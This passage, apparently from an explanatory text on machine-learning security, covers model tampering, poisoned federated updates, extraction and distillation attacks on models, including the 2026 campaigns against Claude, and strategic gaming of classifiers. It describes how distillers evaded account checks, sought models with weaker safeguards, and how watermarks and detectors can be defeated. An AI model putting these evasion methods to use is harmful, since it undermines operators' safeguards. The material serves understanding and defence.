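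The usual remedy is a digital signature. The developer computes a fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A fingerprint alone is weaker, because an adversary who controls the download page can replace both the file and the fingerprint. A valid signature shows who released the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the training was clean. An employee with access to the key can also sign a corrupted model.

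Checking a signature takes an honest user little computing time, but signatures cause more trouble for people who adapt models. Fine-tuning or compressing a model changes its parameters, so the old signature no longer matches. These people have to sign their own versions, and a website that accepted only well-known signers would shut many of them out.

A signature also doesn't protect the copy in the computer's memory, where a fault can flip one of the bits that make up a parameter. In a common 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of a parameter of 0.5 changes it by less than a ten-millionth. Flipping the top bit of the part that stores its order of magnitude turns it into a number with 39 digits. Radiation and ageing chips cause such faults by accident, and security researchers have shown that a program can sometimes cause them in the memory of another program on the same machine. Error-correcting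 memory helps against both kinds of fault. It typically stores 8 extra bits for every 64, which lets it repair any single flipped bit in that group. Customers pay for the extra chips through the price of the service.

### Updates from participants nobody can check

In federated learning, an operator trains a model without holding the data. A server sends the current model to many participants, such as phones or hospitals. Each participant trains the model further on its own records and returns only an update, a list of proposed changes to the parameters. The server averages the updates, applies the result and starts the next round. Hospitals can build a model together without sharing patient files, but the server can't check those files for false records.

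Researchers use the term "Byzantine" for a participant that may send anything, after a 1982 puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. For example, five banks might train a credit model together by averaging the changes they propose. If four propose changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 to one parameter and the fifth honestly proposes 0.2, the average is 0.2. The fifth bank can make the average −1 by sending −5.8 instead. A participant that can roughly guess what the others will send can choose almost any average. False training records, by contrast, affect a model only indirectly, through the changes that training computes from them.

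Robust aggregation replaces the average with the median or the trimmed mean, which resist extreme updates as well as false records. The median of the five proposals is 0.2 whether the fifth bank sends 0.2 or −5.8. Servers can also shrink any update that exceeds a set size. These methods need most participants to be honest, so an adversary who can register under many names may defeat them. A patient adversary can also send updates that stay within the normal spread but push the model slightly in the same direction every round.

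Much of the harm from using the median falls on honest participants with unusual data. If the fifth bank serves farmers who are paid once a year, its true update may be −0.9, and the median will exclude it just as it excludes a fraudulent one. The shared model then works worse for farmers. Using the median can also weaken privacy. An individual update can reveal something about the records behind it, so some federated systems encrypt the updates and let the server recover only their sum. The server then can't take a median without more complex and slower cryptography.

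### Recovering a formula from its answers

A linear scorer such as the lender's is easy to copy. With d features, it has the form

f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

and a copier has to find d weights and the intercept b, which makes d + 1 unknown numbers. Each query gives one equation. If the copier submits a case in which every feature is zero, the answer is b. If it then sets the first feature to 1 and leaves the rest at zero, the answer is w₁ + b, and subtracting b gives w₁. Doing the same for every other feature takes d + 1 queries in all.

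The lender's formula has two weights and a constant, so three queries are enough to copy it. An applicant with no income and no missed payments scores 600, one with an income of 1 and no missed payments scores 610, and one with no income and one missed payment scores 560. The copier can then work out that the weights are 10 and −40. If the lender rejects such odd applications, other queries work too, provided no query's equation follows from the others. With fewer than d + 1 answers, infinitely many formulas fit.

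Many credit models pass the score f(x) through a fixed S-shaped curve, the logistic function, and return the resulting probability p. This doesn't help the lender, since the copier can recover f(x) by computing ln(p / (1 − p)). Rounding helps somewhat, because each answer then gives only a range. If the lender says only "approved" or "refused", the copier can take an approved and a refused application, test the one halfway between them, and keep halving the gap until it locates the boundary. These decisions don't reveal the scale of the scores, since doubling every weight and the intercept leaves all the decisions the same, but the copier doesn't need the scale to predict who gets a loan.

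Limiting answers in this way makes copying slower and more expensive but doesn't prevent it. It also keeps honest applicants who are refused from learning how close the decision was. An operator may still think the limit worthwhile, because a copy can help fraudsters as well as competitors. A fraudster with a copy can test thousands of false applications on it without sending the lender anything suspicious.

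### Why large models lose abilities instead of parameters

The same approach fails for a large neural network. Its output isn't a simple sum, so the equations are very hard to solve, and they don't have a unique solution. Swapping two units in a layer, together with all their connections, rearranges the parameters without changing the network's output. Vassilev and colleagues report that exact extraction is impossible in general, and that even finding a different network with the same behaviour is computationally intractable in the worst case. Parts of a model can still be extracted. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, using numerical details that the company's interface returned along with the text. OpenAI then restricted those details.

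Rivals of a large model's developer mostly want the model's abilities, which they can copy through distillation. The copier sends the "teacher" model a large number of prompts, saves the answers, and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. The student can differ from the teacher in size and design. It learns most from answers that include the teacher's reasoning steps as well as its conclusions. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

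Outsiders can't easily tell how much a student model gains from a rival's model. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* points out that the gain depends on the ability in question and on how well the developer can use the data. The student may also lack the teacher's restrictions, because a developer who collects answers about programming has no reason to collect refusals.

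### The distillation campaigns of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through proxy services that resell it. One of these services managed more than 20,000 accounts at once.

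Anthropic attributed the campaigns by matching internet addresses, technical infrastructure and request metadata, sometimes with help from other companies that had seen the same activity. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic, and request metadata led Anthropic to particular researchers. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's traffic matched its published product plans, and nearly half of it moved to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. This is fairly strong circumstantial evidence, but outsiders can't repeat the matching because Anthropic didn't publish the logs.

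Anthropic next accused Alibaba, in a June letter to US lawmakers. According to Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026), Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges from more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers seven Chinese firms and gives volumes for five.

| Firm | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
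|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These total about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February figure. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, and the periods differ too much to compare the firms directly.

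According to the same report, Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in a ten-day period. The forwarded material included login details for a Russian government database and the internal plans of a Chinese technology company. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's or DeepSeek's own models, so they had no reason to expect that Anthropic would see their data.

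*White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot in July of using Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best public model, to build its own Kimi K3. China replied that its AI sector had made its progress independently, according to *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record, since Fable became public on July 1 and K3 appeared on July 15.

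Xian's dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot built all of K3 from Fable's answers, but Moonshot could still have used them in a late round of fine-tuning, which can take only days. Uren also reported that Anthropic was restoring access to Fable after the US government lifted export controls, so some customers had access before July 1.

In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, repeated the accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six firms, called distillation the core of the firms' development strategy, and said the Chinese government probably knew about it. Their support for the Fable claim is less useful than it looks, because Anthropic's own September report says that Moonshot's relayed traffic went overwhelmingly to the older Opus models. The one attempt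 on Fable that the report describes was by Zhipu, which gave up. The agencies also got some dates wrong. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out later in 2025. These problems cast little doubt on the existence of large campaigns, for which Anthropic has given detailed evidence, but they make it harder to say how much the campaigns contributed to any particular Chinese model.

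### Attack, breach of contract or competition

Vassilev and colleagues count extraction as an attack because it violates confidentiality, whatever the motive. But someone who extracts a model by distillation is an unusual adversary, since they need the predictor to answer as well as possible rather than fail, as a poisoner would want.

Many critics of the accusations see distillation as ordinary competition. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published by the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who calls distillation standard practice and the complaint an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment when the article appeared. In July, specialists outside the dispute argued more narrowly that nobody holds copyright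 in a model's output, so learning from it can't be theft of intellectual property (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

The way the distillers got the output was at least a breach of contract, because Anthropic's terms of service forbid it. Anthropic says the proxy services used false identities and stolen payment cards, which would be fraud regardless of what the buyer did with the answers. According to Just Security's analysis, unauthorized computer access is the criminal charge that fits best, and it is unsettled whether model outputs can be trade secrets. Any indictment would be hard to enforce against people in China.

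Critics also point out that AI companies trained on other people's work without asking. Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading about 500,000 books from pirate libraries, and faced a separate case over collecting posts from Reddit. Just Security replies in its analysis that the distillers deliberately used thousands of fake accounts to get around access controls, that American companies can be sued at home, and that the US government has its own interest in keeping these abilities out of the Chinese military.

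The first part of this reply is not very convincing, because Anthropic didn't get the pirated books by an authorized route either. The difference in legal recourse is real, since the authors got paid and Anthropic is unlikely to recover anything from a developer in China. The military argument may justify sanctions without settling who behaved worse. It concerns where the abilities end up, so it would not apply to a company in an allied country that distilled Claude in the same way.

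US lawmakers have struggled to decide which of these wrongs to outlaw. By late July the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act without objection. Critics said the bill relied too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that a company can rewrite at any time (何, 2026, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, in Chinese). They proposed covering only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and wanted public evidence for each firm the government puts on its planned list of offenders. Their definition would better protect ordinary researchers, but it might miss SenseTime, which according to Anthropic bought transcripts from vendors who had logged other people's conversations with Claude.

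The bill had apparently still not become law in mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it. A bipartisan bill from October would have the standards agency NIST develop guidance against distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The executive branch has been cautious about punishing firms directly. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. China has since warned of countermeasures if the US tries to constrain its AI models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation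 attacks*).

### Watching accounts, limiting answers and marking text

Without effective sanctions, operators have to rely mainly on their own defences. A single prompt from a distiller may look harmless, so operators search for patterns, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at one valuable skill. The three agencies also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and ban them together, because proxy services quickly replace accounts that it bans one at a time.

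Even an accurate detector can inconvenience many honest users. Suppose 1,000 of an operator's million accounts belong to distillers, and the detector flags 95 percent of those and 0.1 percent of the others. It will flag 950 distillers and 999 honest customers. Customers with large automated workloads, such as companies that test software, are the most likely to be wrongly flagged.

Anthropic can require users it suspects to prove their identity, but honest users then lose some privacy, and those without suitable documents are shut out. According to Uren, resellers also get around this check by forging identity papers or sending agents to low-income countries to recruit people who will pass it in person. They sell access to Claude for 70 to 90 percent less than the official price, partly because they can sell the logs of their customers' conversations to model developers.

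Operators can also make the answers less useful for training. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and Anthropic stops new programming accounts from editing what came before that reasoning in a conversation. Both measures also hinder honest users, because a summary makes it harder to find where an answer went wrong, and some developers have legitimate reasons to edit earlier messages. The agencies also advise companies to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. This seems the riskiest measure for honest users, because a hospital mistaken for a distiller may never find out that it is getting slightly worse answers, whereas someone whose account is blocked by mistake can complain.

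A watermark makes a model's answers traceable while leaving them usable. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at every step, and the model chooses from one half slightly more often. Ordinary text of 200 words would contain about 100 words from the favoured half, and seldom more than 115. A text of that length with 140 almost certainly came from the watermarked model. A student model trained on enough watermarked text may learn the same bias, which gives the operator some evidence of copying.

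The watermark's bias toward certain words has to be small, or the writing gets worse, and the method hardly works where only one word is correct, as in much computer code. Paraphrasing can remove the watermark. The watermark can also implicate the wrong developer, because people post chatbot answers all over the web, and a model trained on web pages may pick up the watermark even if its developer never queried the chatbot.

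Some evidence suggests that these defences slow distillers down. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that better safeguards were part of the reason Zhipu had not finished its next flagship model on schedule. This is a single anonymous source, and a US rule that took effect on November 19, which restricts Chinese firms' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres, threatens to delay the model further. Anthropic's report also suggests that distillers can switch to other models when one is well defended. When Zhipu gave up on Fable's cybersecurity abilities, it turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, because its staff thought their safeguards were weaker.

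The use of purchased transcripts is harder to stop, because the queries came from ordinary users with ordinary questions and don't look unusual. The operator may have no way of knowing that someone later sold the answers.

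## Gaming by the people a predictor judges

Loan applicants may game a lender's model to get approved, but they rarely want to break or copy it. Researchers in strategic classification look for classifiers that stay accurate when people game them. Hardt and colleagues use "gaming" only for methods that are within the rules, but the mathematics is the same if people lie.

### A published rule and the response to it

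In the standard leader-follower version, the operator publishes a rule f, which gives 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Someone whose true features are x then makes their best response Δ(x), the file x′ that maximises

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where c is again the cost of the change. The operator wants the rule with the smallest error after everyone has moved:

err(f) = P[f(Δ(x)) ≠ y]

Here y is 1 for people who really qualify and 0 for the rest. In this model, y stays the same whatever people do to their files, so every change counts as gaming. The model therefore leaves out causal features, meaning features that make someone a better risk when those features change.

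Suppose a lender approves applicants whose credit score meets a cut-off, and applicants are qualified if their true score is at least 600. Applicants will fake up to 100 points to get approved, but no more. A cut-off of 600 makes no mistakes on data from before anyone faked their score. Once the lender publishes that cut-off, applicants with true scores from 500 to 599 fake enough points to reach it, and the lender approves them too. If the lender raises the cut-off to 700, an applicant with a true score of 600 will fake the 100 points needed but one with 599 won't, so the lender again approves all the qualified applicants and no others.

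This accuracy leaves qualified applicants worse off. Someone with 650 points used to get the loan without spending anything, and now has to spend 0.5 to fake 50 points. Someone with exactly 600 points has to spend as much as the loan is worth. Applicants below 600 no longer fake points, because reaching 700 would cost them more than the loan is worth. As a result, the lender wants to approve everyone who still games the score.

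### When the operator can find the best rule

Choosing a cut-off is easy with one score and a known cost, but most applications have many features. Hardt and colleagues proved that the problem remains easy if the cost is separable, which means that it has the form

c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}

In the simplest case, c₁ and c₂ are the same function, which assigns a price to each possible file. Parents with 50 books who want to look like parents with 100 must buy 50 more, but they pay nothing to look like parents with fewer books.

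With costs like these, people who need to move will choose the cheapest file the operator accepts. If that file has price t, everyone who can afford to reach t gets in, whatever else the operator accepts. The operator therefore loses nothing by accepting every file with a price of at least t, and only has to choose t. It can test different values on a sample of labelled examples, allowing each time for how far people will move. Hardt and colleagues show that, with enough examples, this method almost certainly finds a rule whose error is as close as the operator likes to the smallest possible for any published yes-or-no rule. The computing time stays manageable even if the true boundary between qualified and unqualified people is too complicated for any efficient algorithm to learn.

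The smallest possible error may still be large. If a good and a bad borrower have files that are equally hard to produce, each can swap their file for the other's without effort or expense, and no fixed rule can tell them apart. In effect, the operator ranks people by how hard their files are to imitate, which helps only if that difficulty correlates with the quality the operator cares about.

Hardt and colleagues extend their algorithm to general costs by showing that any cost function on a finite set of files is the minimum of several separable ones, but the running time grows exponentially with the number of separable functions. They also prove that, for general costs, no efficient algorithm can always get very close to the best result unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. This holds even if the costs behave like ordinary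 distances and the operator already knows who is qualified. The result covers only the hardest cases and very close approximations, so an operator may still find a reasonable rule for a particular population.

The method also requires the operator to know what each change costs the people being judged. To test how much errors in these costs matter, Hardt and colleagues used 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian site for rating places, half of them spam. They assigned a high cost to removing a link or a phone number, because the message would then earn the spammer less, and a low cost to changing the number of words. Then they simulated spammers whose real costs differed from those built into the algorithm. The algorithm still beat a standard classifier once there was even a small amount of gaming, and a combination of the two often did better than either. The researchers described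 their cost figures as rather arbitrary. The simulation therefore shows that the method tolerates some error in the costs, but it does not measure how far off a real operator's estimates would be.

### Who pays for a higher cut-off

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, introduced a measure of what gaming costs the people who deserve a good result. The social burden of a rule is the average, over all qualified people, of the lowest cost at which each could get approved:

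B(f) = E[min c(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) = 1 | y = 1]

For four qualified applicants with 600, 650, 700 and 750 points, a cut-off of 600 imposes no burden. With a cut-off of 700, they need to spend 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the burden is the average, 0.375. This average includes applicants who would give up rather than spend the amount needed.

Milli and colleagues prove that if a rule is more accurate under gaming than the naive cut-off, its social burden must also be higher, because the operator can gain accuracy only by raising the bar, and a higher bar always makes some qualified person put in more effort to pass. An operator can still compromise. A cut-off of 650 lowers the burden on the four applicants to 0.125 but lets unqualified people with 550 to 599 points get loans. The right compromise depends on the stakes. After a natural disaster, for instance, people who need aid can't spend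 much on proving it, but every false claim uses up money that someone else needs. Milli and colleagues also suggest raising a cut-off gradually, because people take time to learn how to game a new rule. They mention self-published romance authors who traded tips in private chat groups on exploiting Amazon's book recommendations.

The proof assumes that people can exchange one file for another that looks equally promising without effort or expense. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, object that a student can't trade away activities for a higher test score, or change last year's grades at all. In their model, some features can be harder to change than others, and the difficulty can differ between two groups.

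Suppose members of group A pay 0.01 per point, as before, but members of group B pay 0.02 and can afford only 50 points. Costs can differ even when fees are the same, because the same sum means more to a poorer person and some groups can more easily learn how scoring works. The lender has to use one cut-off for everybody. At 700 it judges group A correctly but refuses qualified members of B with 600 to 649 points. At 650 it judges group B correctly but approves unqualified members of A with 550 to 599 points. In between, it makes some mistakes of each kind. Hu and colleagues prove that this pattern is general in their model. However the operator weighs the two kinds of mistake, it wrongly approves only members of the group with lower costs and wrongly refuses only members of the other group.

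Hu and colleagues found cases in which trying to help the group with higher costs by subsidising it leaves both groups worse off. In the credit example, suppose the lender has settled on a cut-off of 650 and then starts paying half of group B's costs. Everyone can now afford 100 points, so the lender raises the cut-off to 700 and stops making mistakes. A member of B with 620 points, who used to pay 0.6, now pays 0.8 even with the subsidy. One with 650 points used to pay nothing and now pays 0.5. No one in either group gains, and the lender gains only if the subsidy costs it less than the mistakes did.

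Groups can also bear unequal burdens when raising a score by a point is equally hard for everyone. In the Federal Reserve's sample, Milli and colleagues found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. A larger share of them therefore start below any cut-off, and raising the cut-off widens the gap in burden. The scores are real, but the researchers assumed how hard they are to raise, so the data confirm only the direction of the effect, not its size.

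### Anticipating the response during training

An operator with a complicated model can't simply shift a cut-off by 100 points. In *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) build the applicants' response into training instead. For each candidate rule, the computer works out how every person in the training set would change their file, and then measures the loss on the changed files:

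minimise Σ ℓ(f(Δ(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

With a cut-off of 600, for example, the computer would move everyone with 500 to 599 points up to 600 and count each of them as a mistake, which pushes the cut-off up. The procedure resembles adversarial training, except that it simulates the changes that help the applicant most instead of those that most increase the model's error.

The main technical obstacle is that best responses are abrupt. A tiny change to the rule can make someone move 100 points or stop trying, whereas standard training methods rely on how the loss changes when the parameters change slightly. Levanon and Rosenfeld therefore replace the sharp boundary between refusal and approval with a smooth curve when they simulate responses. Podimata (2025), in the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, notes that this approach has been tested in experiments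 but has no theoretical guarantees, and that the operator's loss does change abruptly in many of the situations that motivate the field.

When the cost of faking is uncertain, the method can prepare for the worst of several possibilities. If each faked point costs between 0.008 and 0.0125, the most that applicants will fake is between 80 and 125 points, and the ideal cut-off is between 680 and 725. A cautious lender would choose about 702, and would then misjudge applicants within a range of at most about 23 points, whichever cost is right. Levanon and Rosenfeld also add a penalty for rules that treat applicants badly, for example by making it too hard for refused applicants to reverse the decision. In their experiments, the penalty greatly benefited users for a small loss of accuracy, which is possible because the game isn't zero-sum.

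Training of this kind automatically gives less weight to features that are easy to fake. Milli and colleagues give the example of a social network that ranks pages. The number of likes may predict a page's quality well, but anyone can buy likes, so a robust model will give them little weight. An operator can also drop such a feature, which is simpler and spares honest people the expense of keeping up with those who fake it. Universities that stop asking for standardised test scores save their applicants hundreds of dollars each, and they lose little accuracy if the scores improved admissions only slightly.

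Dropping a feature loses more useful information when many people don't game it, because the feature may be the best evidence the operator has about those people. The remaining features aren't necessarily fairer. A test score is much harder to raise than a count of likes, but as Hu and colleagues note, students who can pay for preparation courses and repeated attempts have an advantage.

### Leaving part of the decision to chance

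Faking is worthwhile because one more point can raise an applicant's chance of approval from zero to 100%. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, study rules that remove this jump. The lender could refuse everyone with 550 points or fewer, approve everyone with at least 650, and in between raise the chance of approval by one percentage point for each point of score. An extra point then brings an expected benefit of 0.01 and costs 0.01 to fake, so nobody gains by faking.

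If true scores are spread evenly from 500 to 700, this lender misjudges 12.5 percent of applicants, but no applicant spends anything. With a cut-off of 700, it misjudges nobody, but the qualified half of the applicants spend 0.5 each on average, or 0.25 per applicant overall. Braverman and Garg define a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus what qualified people spend. By this measure, the random rule scores 0.875 and the cut-off 0.75. They prove that when people have a single feature and it costs nothing to look worse, some rule that gives nobody a reason to change that feature is always the most efficient.

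Randomness can improve accuracy when a lender cannot set a stricter standard. Suppose approval is worth 1 to an applicant, and half of all applicants are unqualified but can copy a qualified person's file at a cost of 0.5. If no better file exists, any fixed rule gets half of the cases wrong. Now suppose the lender always approves the better file and approves the worse one half the time. The expected gain from copying is then 0.5, which only offsets its cost, so nobody copies and the lender is right 75 percent of the time.

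The lender may struggle to keep its promise to use the lottery. Once everyone has submitted an honest file, the lender can see who is qualified and would do better by replacing the lottery with a cut-off of 600. Applicants who expect this will start faking again. Braverman and Garg prove that every random rule that is more accurate than the best fixed rule has this weakness. The law may also require lenders to give people with identical files the same answer, and someone who can apply to several lenders gets several draws.

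They propose instead making the features themselves noisier, for instance by restricting what information an institution may collect. An institution can't go back on this so easily, because it never sees the exact figures. In some of their examples, which use carefully chosen numbers, noise made decisions both more accurate and more equal between two groups that differ in how easily they can game the features. But noise generally also hides real differences between applicants.

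### Keeping the rule secret

Many operators prefer not to publish their rules, so applicants have to guess them, usually from what happened to people they know. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) study an operator that raises its cut-off as though everyone knew the rule, but keeps the rule secret. They define the price of opacity as the operator's error when people respond to their own estimate of the rule, minus its error when people respond to the real rule. If the price is positive, publishing the rule would lower the operator's error.

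A small error in what applicants believe about a secret cut-off can change the result for many of them. Say the lender's cut-off is 700 and applicants believe it is 690. Those with 600 to 689 points fake their way to 690, and those with 690 to 699 think they are already safe. The lender refuses them all, although all are qualified. The 10-point error changes the result across a 100-point range because gaming gathers applicants at 690, just below the real cut-off. Overestimates do less harm. If applicants believe the cut-off is 710, only those with 600 to 609 points give up and lose the loan.

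Ghalme and colleagues prove that the price of opacity is positive whenever the share of people whose result changes in this way is more than twice the published rule's error. These people would be approved under the published rule but are refused under the secret one. Refusing them helps the lender only if approving them would have been a mistake, and the share of mistaken approvals can't exceed the published rule's error. So if the share of people affected is more than twice that error, most of the new refusals must be wrong.

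Secrecy can also reduce the lender's mistakes. If the secret cut-off is 600 and applicants believe it is 590, unqualified people with 500 to 599 points fall short, and the lender makes no mistakes. Secrecy can therefore protect an operator that has taken no other measures against gaming, but it may hurt one that has already raised its cut-off.

Ghalme and colleagues estimated the effect of keeping a lending rule secret, using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. They simulated applicants who each learned the rule from a limited number of other people's results. When applicants saw only a few results, the secret rule was about 9 percentage points less accurate than the same rule would have been if published, and about half of the qualified applicants missed out on a loan they would have got under the published rule. With 4,096 results each, far more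 than anyone could collect from friends, the difference in accuracy was still about 4 points.

Prosper also recorded who knew whom, so the researchers could trace individual cases. One simulated applicant would have been approved with an unchanged file. But all except one of the applicant's contacts had been refused, which distorted the applicant's picture of the rule so much that the applicant changed the file and was refused. Keeping the rule secret thus favours people with many contacts, or with contacts whose results happen to be informative.

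Applicants may also learn from past rules, for example when universities publish last year's cut-off scores. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study an operator that judges people one after another and corrects its rule as it goes. The applicants can't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of the earlier ones, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one after it. If γ is close to 0, they consider almost only the most recent past rule, while if it is close to 1, they also give weight to much older ones.

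Hiding the current rule can, in the worst case, multiply the operator's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9, because, roughly speaking, people go on responding to old rules after the operator has corrected them. In other cases the multiplier is the largest number of different true files that people can disguise as the same file. An applicant who knows that no change will help leaves the file alone, and the operator learns something from that, whereas a misinformed applicant may change it pointlessly. Shao and colleagues also give an algorithm that limits the increase to about the product of the two multipliers.

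These limits apply to the most unfavourable sequence of applicants, when the operator doesn't randomise and a perfect rule exists. They don't show that a typical lender would make fewer mistakes by publishing its model. Ghalme and colleagues' figures are more relevant to that question but depend on simulated behaviour. Together, the two papers undermine the common belief that secrecy can't hurt the operator. Secrecy can hurt because the operator no longer knows what people are responding to. Ghalme and colleagues show that an operator that can predict its applicants' beliefs can train for them just as it would for a published rule.

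### People who miss the mark

Podimata reports that the vast majority of work in the field assumes people choose their best response, and that most of it also assumes they know the rule. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, argue that these assumptions fit the evidence badly and lead to bad rules. Moritz Hardt helped found the field.

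If applicants were perfectly rational and informed, a cut-off of 700 would leave nobody with a score between 600 and 699 and many people at exactly 700. Differences in how hard it is for people to raise their scores wouldn't change this pattern much, because those who raised their scores would still stop at 700. Yet Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that American credit scores from 2003, when lenders commonly required 620 points for their best rates, show no jump at 620 and no gap below it. This isn't conclusive, because lenders used different cut-offs and also considered other factors. Similarly, the review site Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, which gives a restaurant just below a rounding point a strong reason to plant a few fake reviews, but researchers found no significant jump at those points.

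Until 2012, school exams in New York showed jumps in the number of scores just above the pass mark. Teachers caused them, since they marked the papers, knew the pass mark and could raise a student's score to just above it. The jumps disappeared after the marking was reformed, although students had as much reason as ever to pass. The rational model of gaming seems to describe people with exact knowledge and full control, which most applicants lack.

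Even people who know the rule respond unevenly. In a field experiment in Kenya, Björkegren and colleagues paid participants if an app guessed from their behaviour that they had a high income. Participants who saw the app's formula mostly changed their behaviour in the right direction, but by amounts that varied widely. Those who didn't see it often moved in the wrong direction.

Small departures from perfect gaming can upset the theory's predictions about retraining. Suppose the lender uses a cut-off of 700 and everyone games perfectly. No one has a score between 600 and 699, so the lender sees no reason in the data to change the rule. Now suppose a few applicants never game. If the lender can find out that applicants in that range are good risks, it will lower the cut-off. The others will then start faking from lower scores, and the lender will have to raise it again. For a rule based on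 one score, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that no cut-off is stable if any share of the population, however small, never games.

They also show that an operator who assumes perfect gaming will be too harsh. They consider all models of behaviour in which nobody goes to more trouble than approval is worth and nobody is worse off when the cut-off is lower. Under mild conditions, the rational model, which assumes perfect gaming, leads to the highest cut-off of these and so to the largest social burden. An operator who adopts it without good evidence therefore burdens qualified people to guard against a threat that may be smaller than the operator thinks.

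Their alternative, the noisy-response model, assumes that each person responds rationally to a slightly wrong version of the rule. The errors are random, so some people overshoot and others fall short, even if the rule is public. For example, there might be two applicants at every score, one who aims 10 points too low and one who aims 10 points too high. With a cut-off of 700, the lender wrongly refuses all 100 low aimers with 600 to 699 points, and also the 10 high aimers with 600 to 609, who think the loan is out of reach. With a cut-off of 600, its only mistakes are accepting the 90 high aimers with 510 to 599 points. The naive rule (600) now makes fewer mistakes than the strict one (700), 90 rather than 110, and imposes no burden.

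In the general version of the model, scores spread out smoothly instead of piling up at the cut-off, and at least one cut-off is stable, meaning that small adjustments don't improve it. The best cut-off is lower than it would be under perfect gaming, and the gap closes as the errors shrink. An operator can estimate the size of the errors and the costs by studying individuals before deployment. But the model assumes that people aim at roughly the right target, so it is a better fit for Kenyan participants who saw the formula than for those who didn't.

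People also learn from each other over time and deal with more than one institution. In *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025) model this with evolutionary game theory, in which more successful strategies spread through a population. Lenders choose a low, medium or high cut-off. Unqualified users either fake their qualifications, which is easier, or improve. Qualified users either make an extra effort or do nothing. In the basic version, lenders tend to become strict and users bear a heavy burden. This burden falls if lenders get better at detecting fakes. When detection is imperfect, telling refused applicants how they could qualify helps.

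Couto and colleagues also find that lenders can lose by retraining too quickly, because this can lead most unqualified users to fake. The result comes from a theoretical model without data on real lenders, but it is a reason not to treat frequent retraining as a defence against gaming.

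## Telling gaming from genuine improvement

A lender that raises its cut-off from 600 to 700 to stop gaming assumes that applicants can change their scores but not whether they will repay. Suppose instead that applicants raise their scores by paying off debts, which makes them better risks, and that they will again raise them by at most 100 points. With the cut-off at 600, applicants with 500 to 599 points pay off enough debt to reach it, and the lender rightly approves them. If the cut-off is 700, none of these applicants tries, because each would need more than 100 points. The lender still makes no mistakes under the stricter rule, but it loses all the new good borrowers it would have gained under the milder one.

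### Causal and non-causal features

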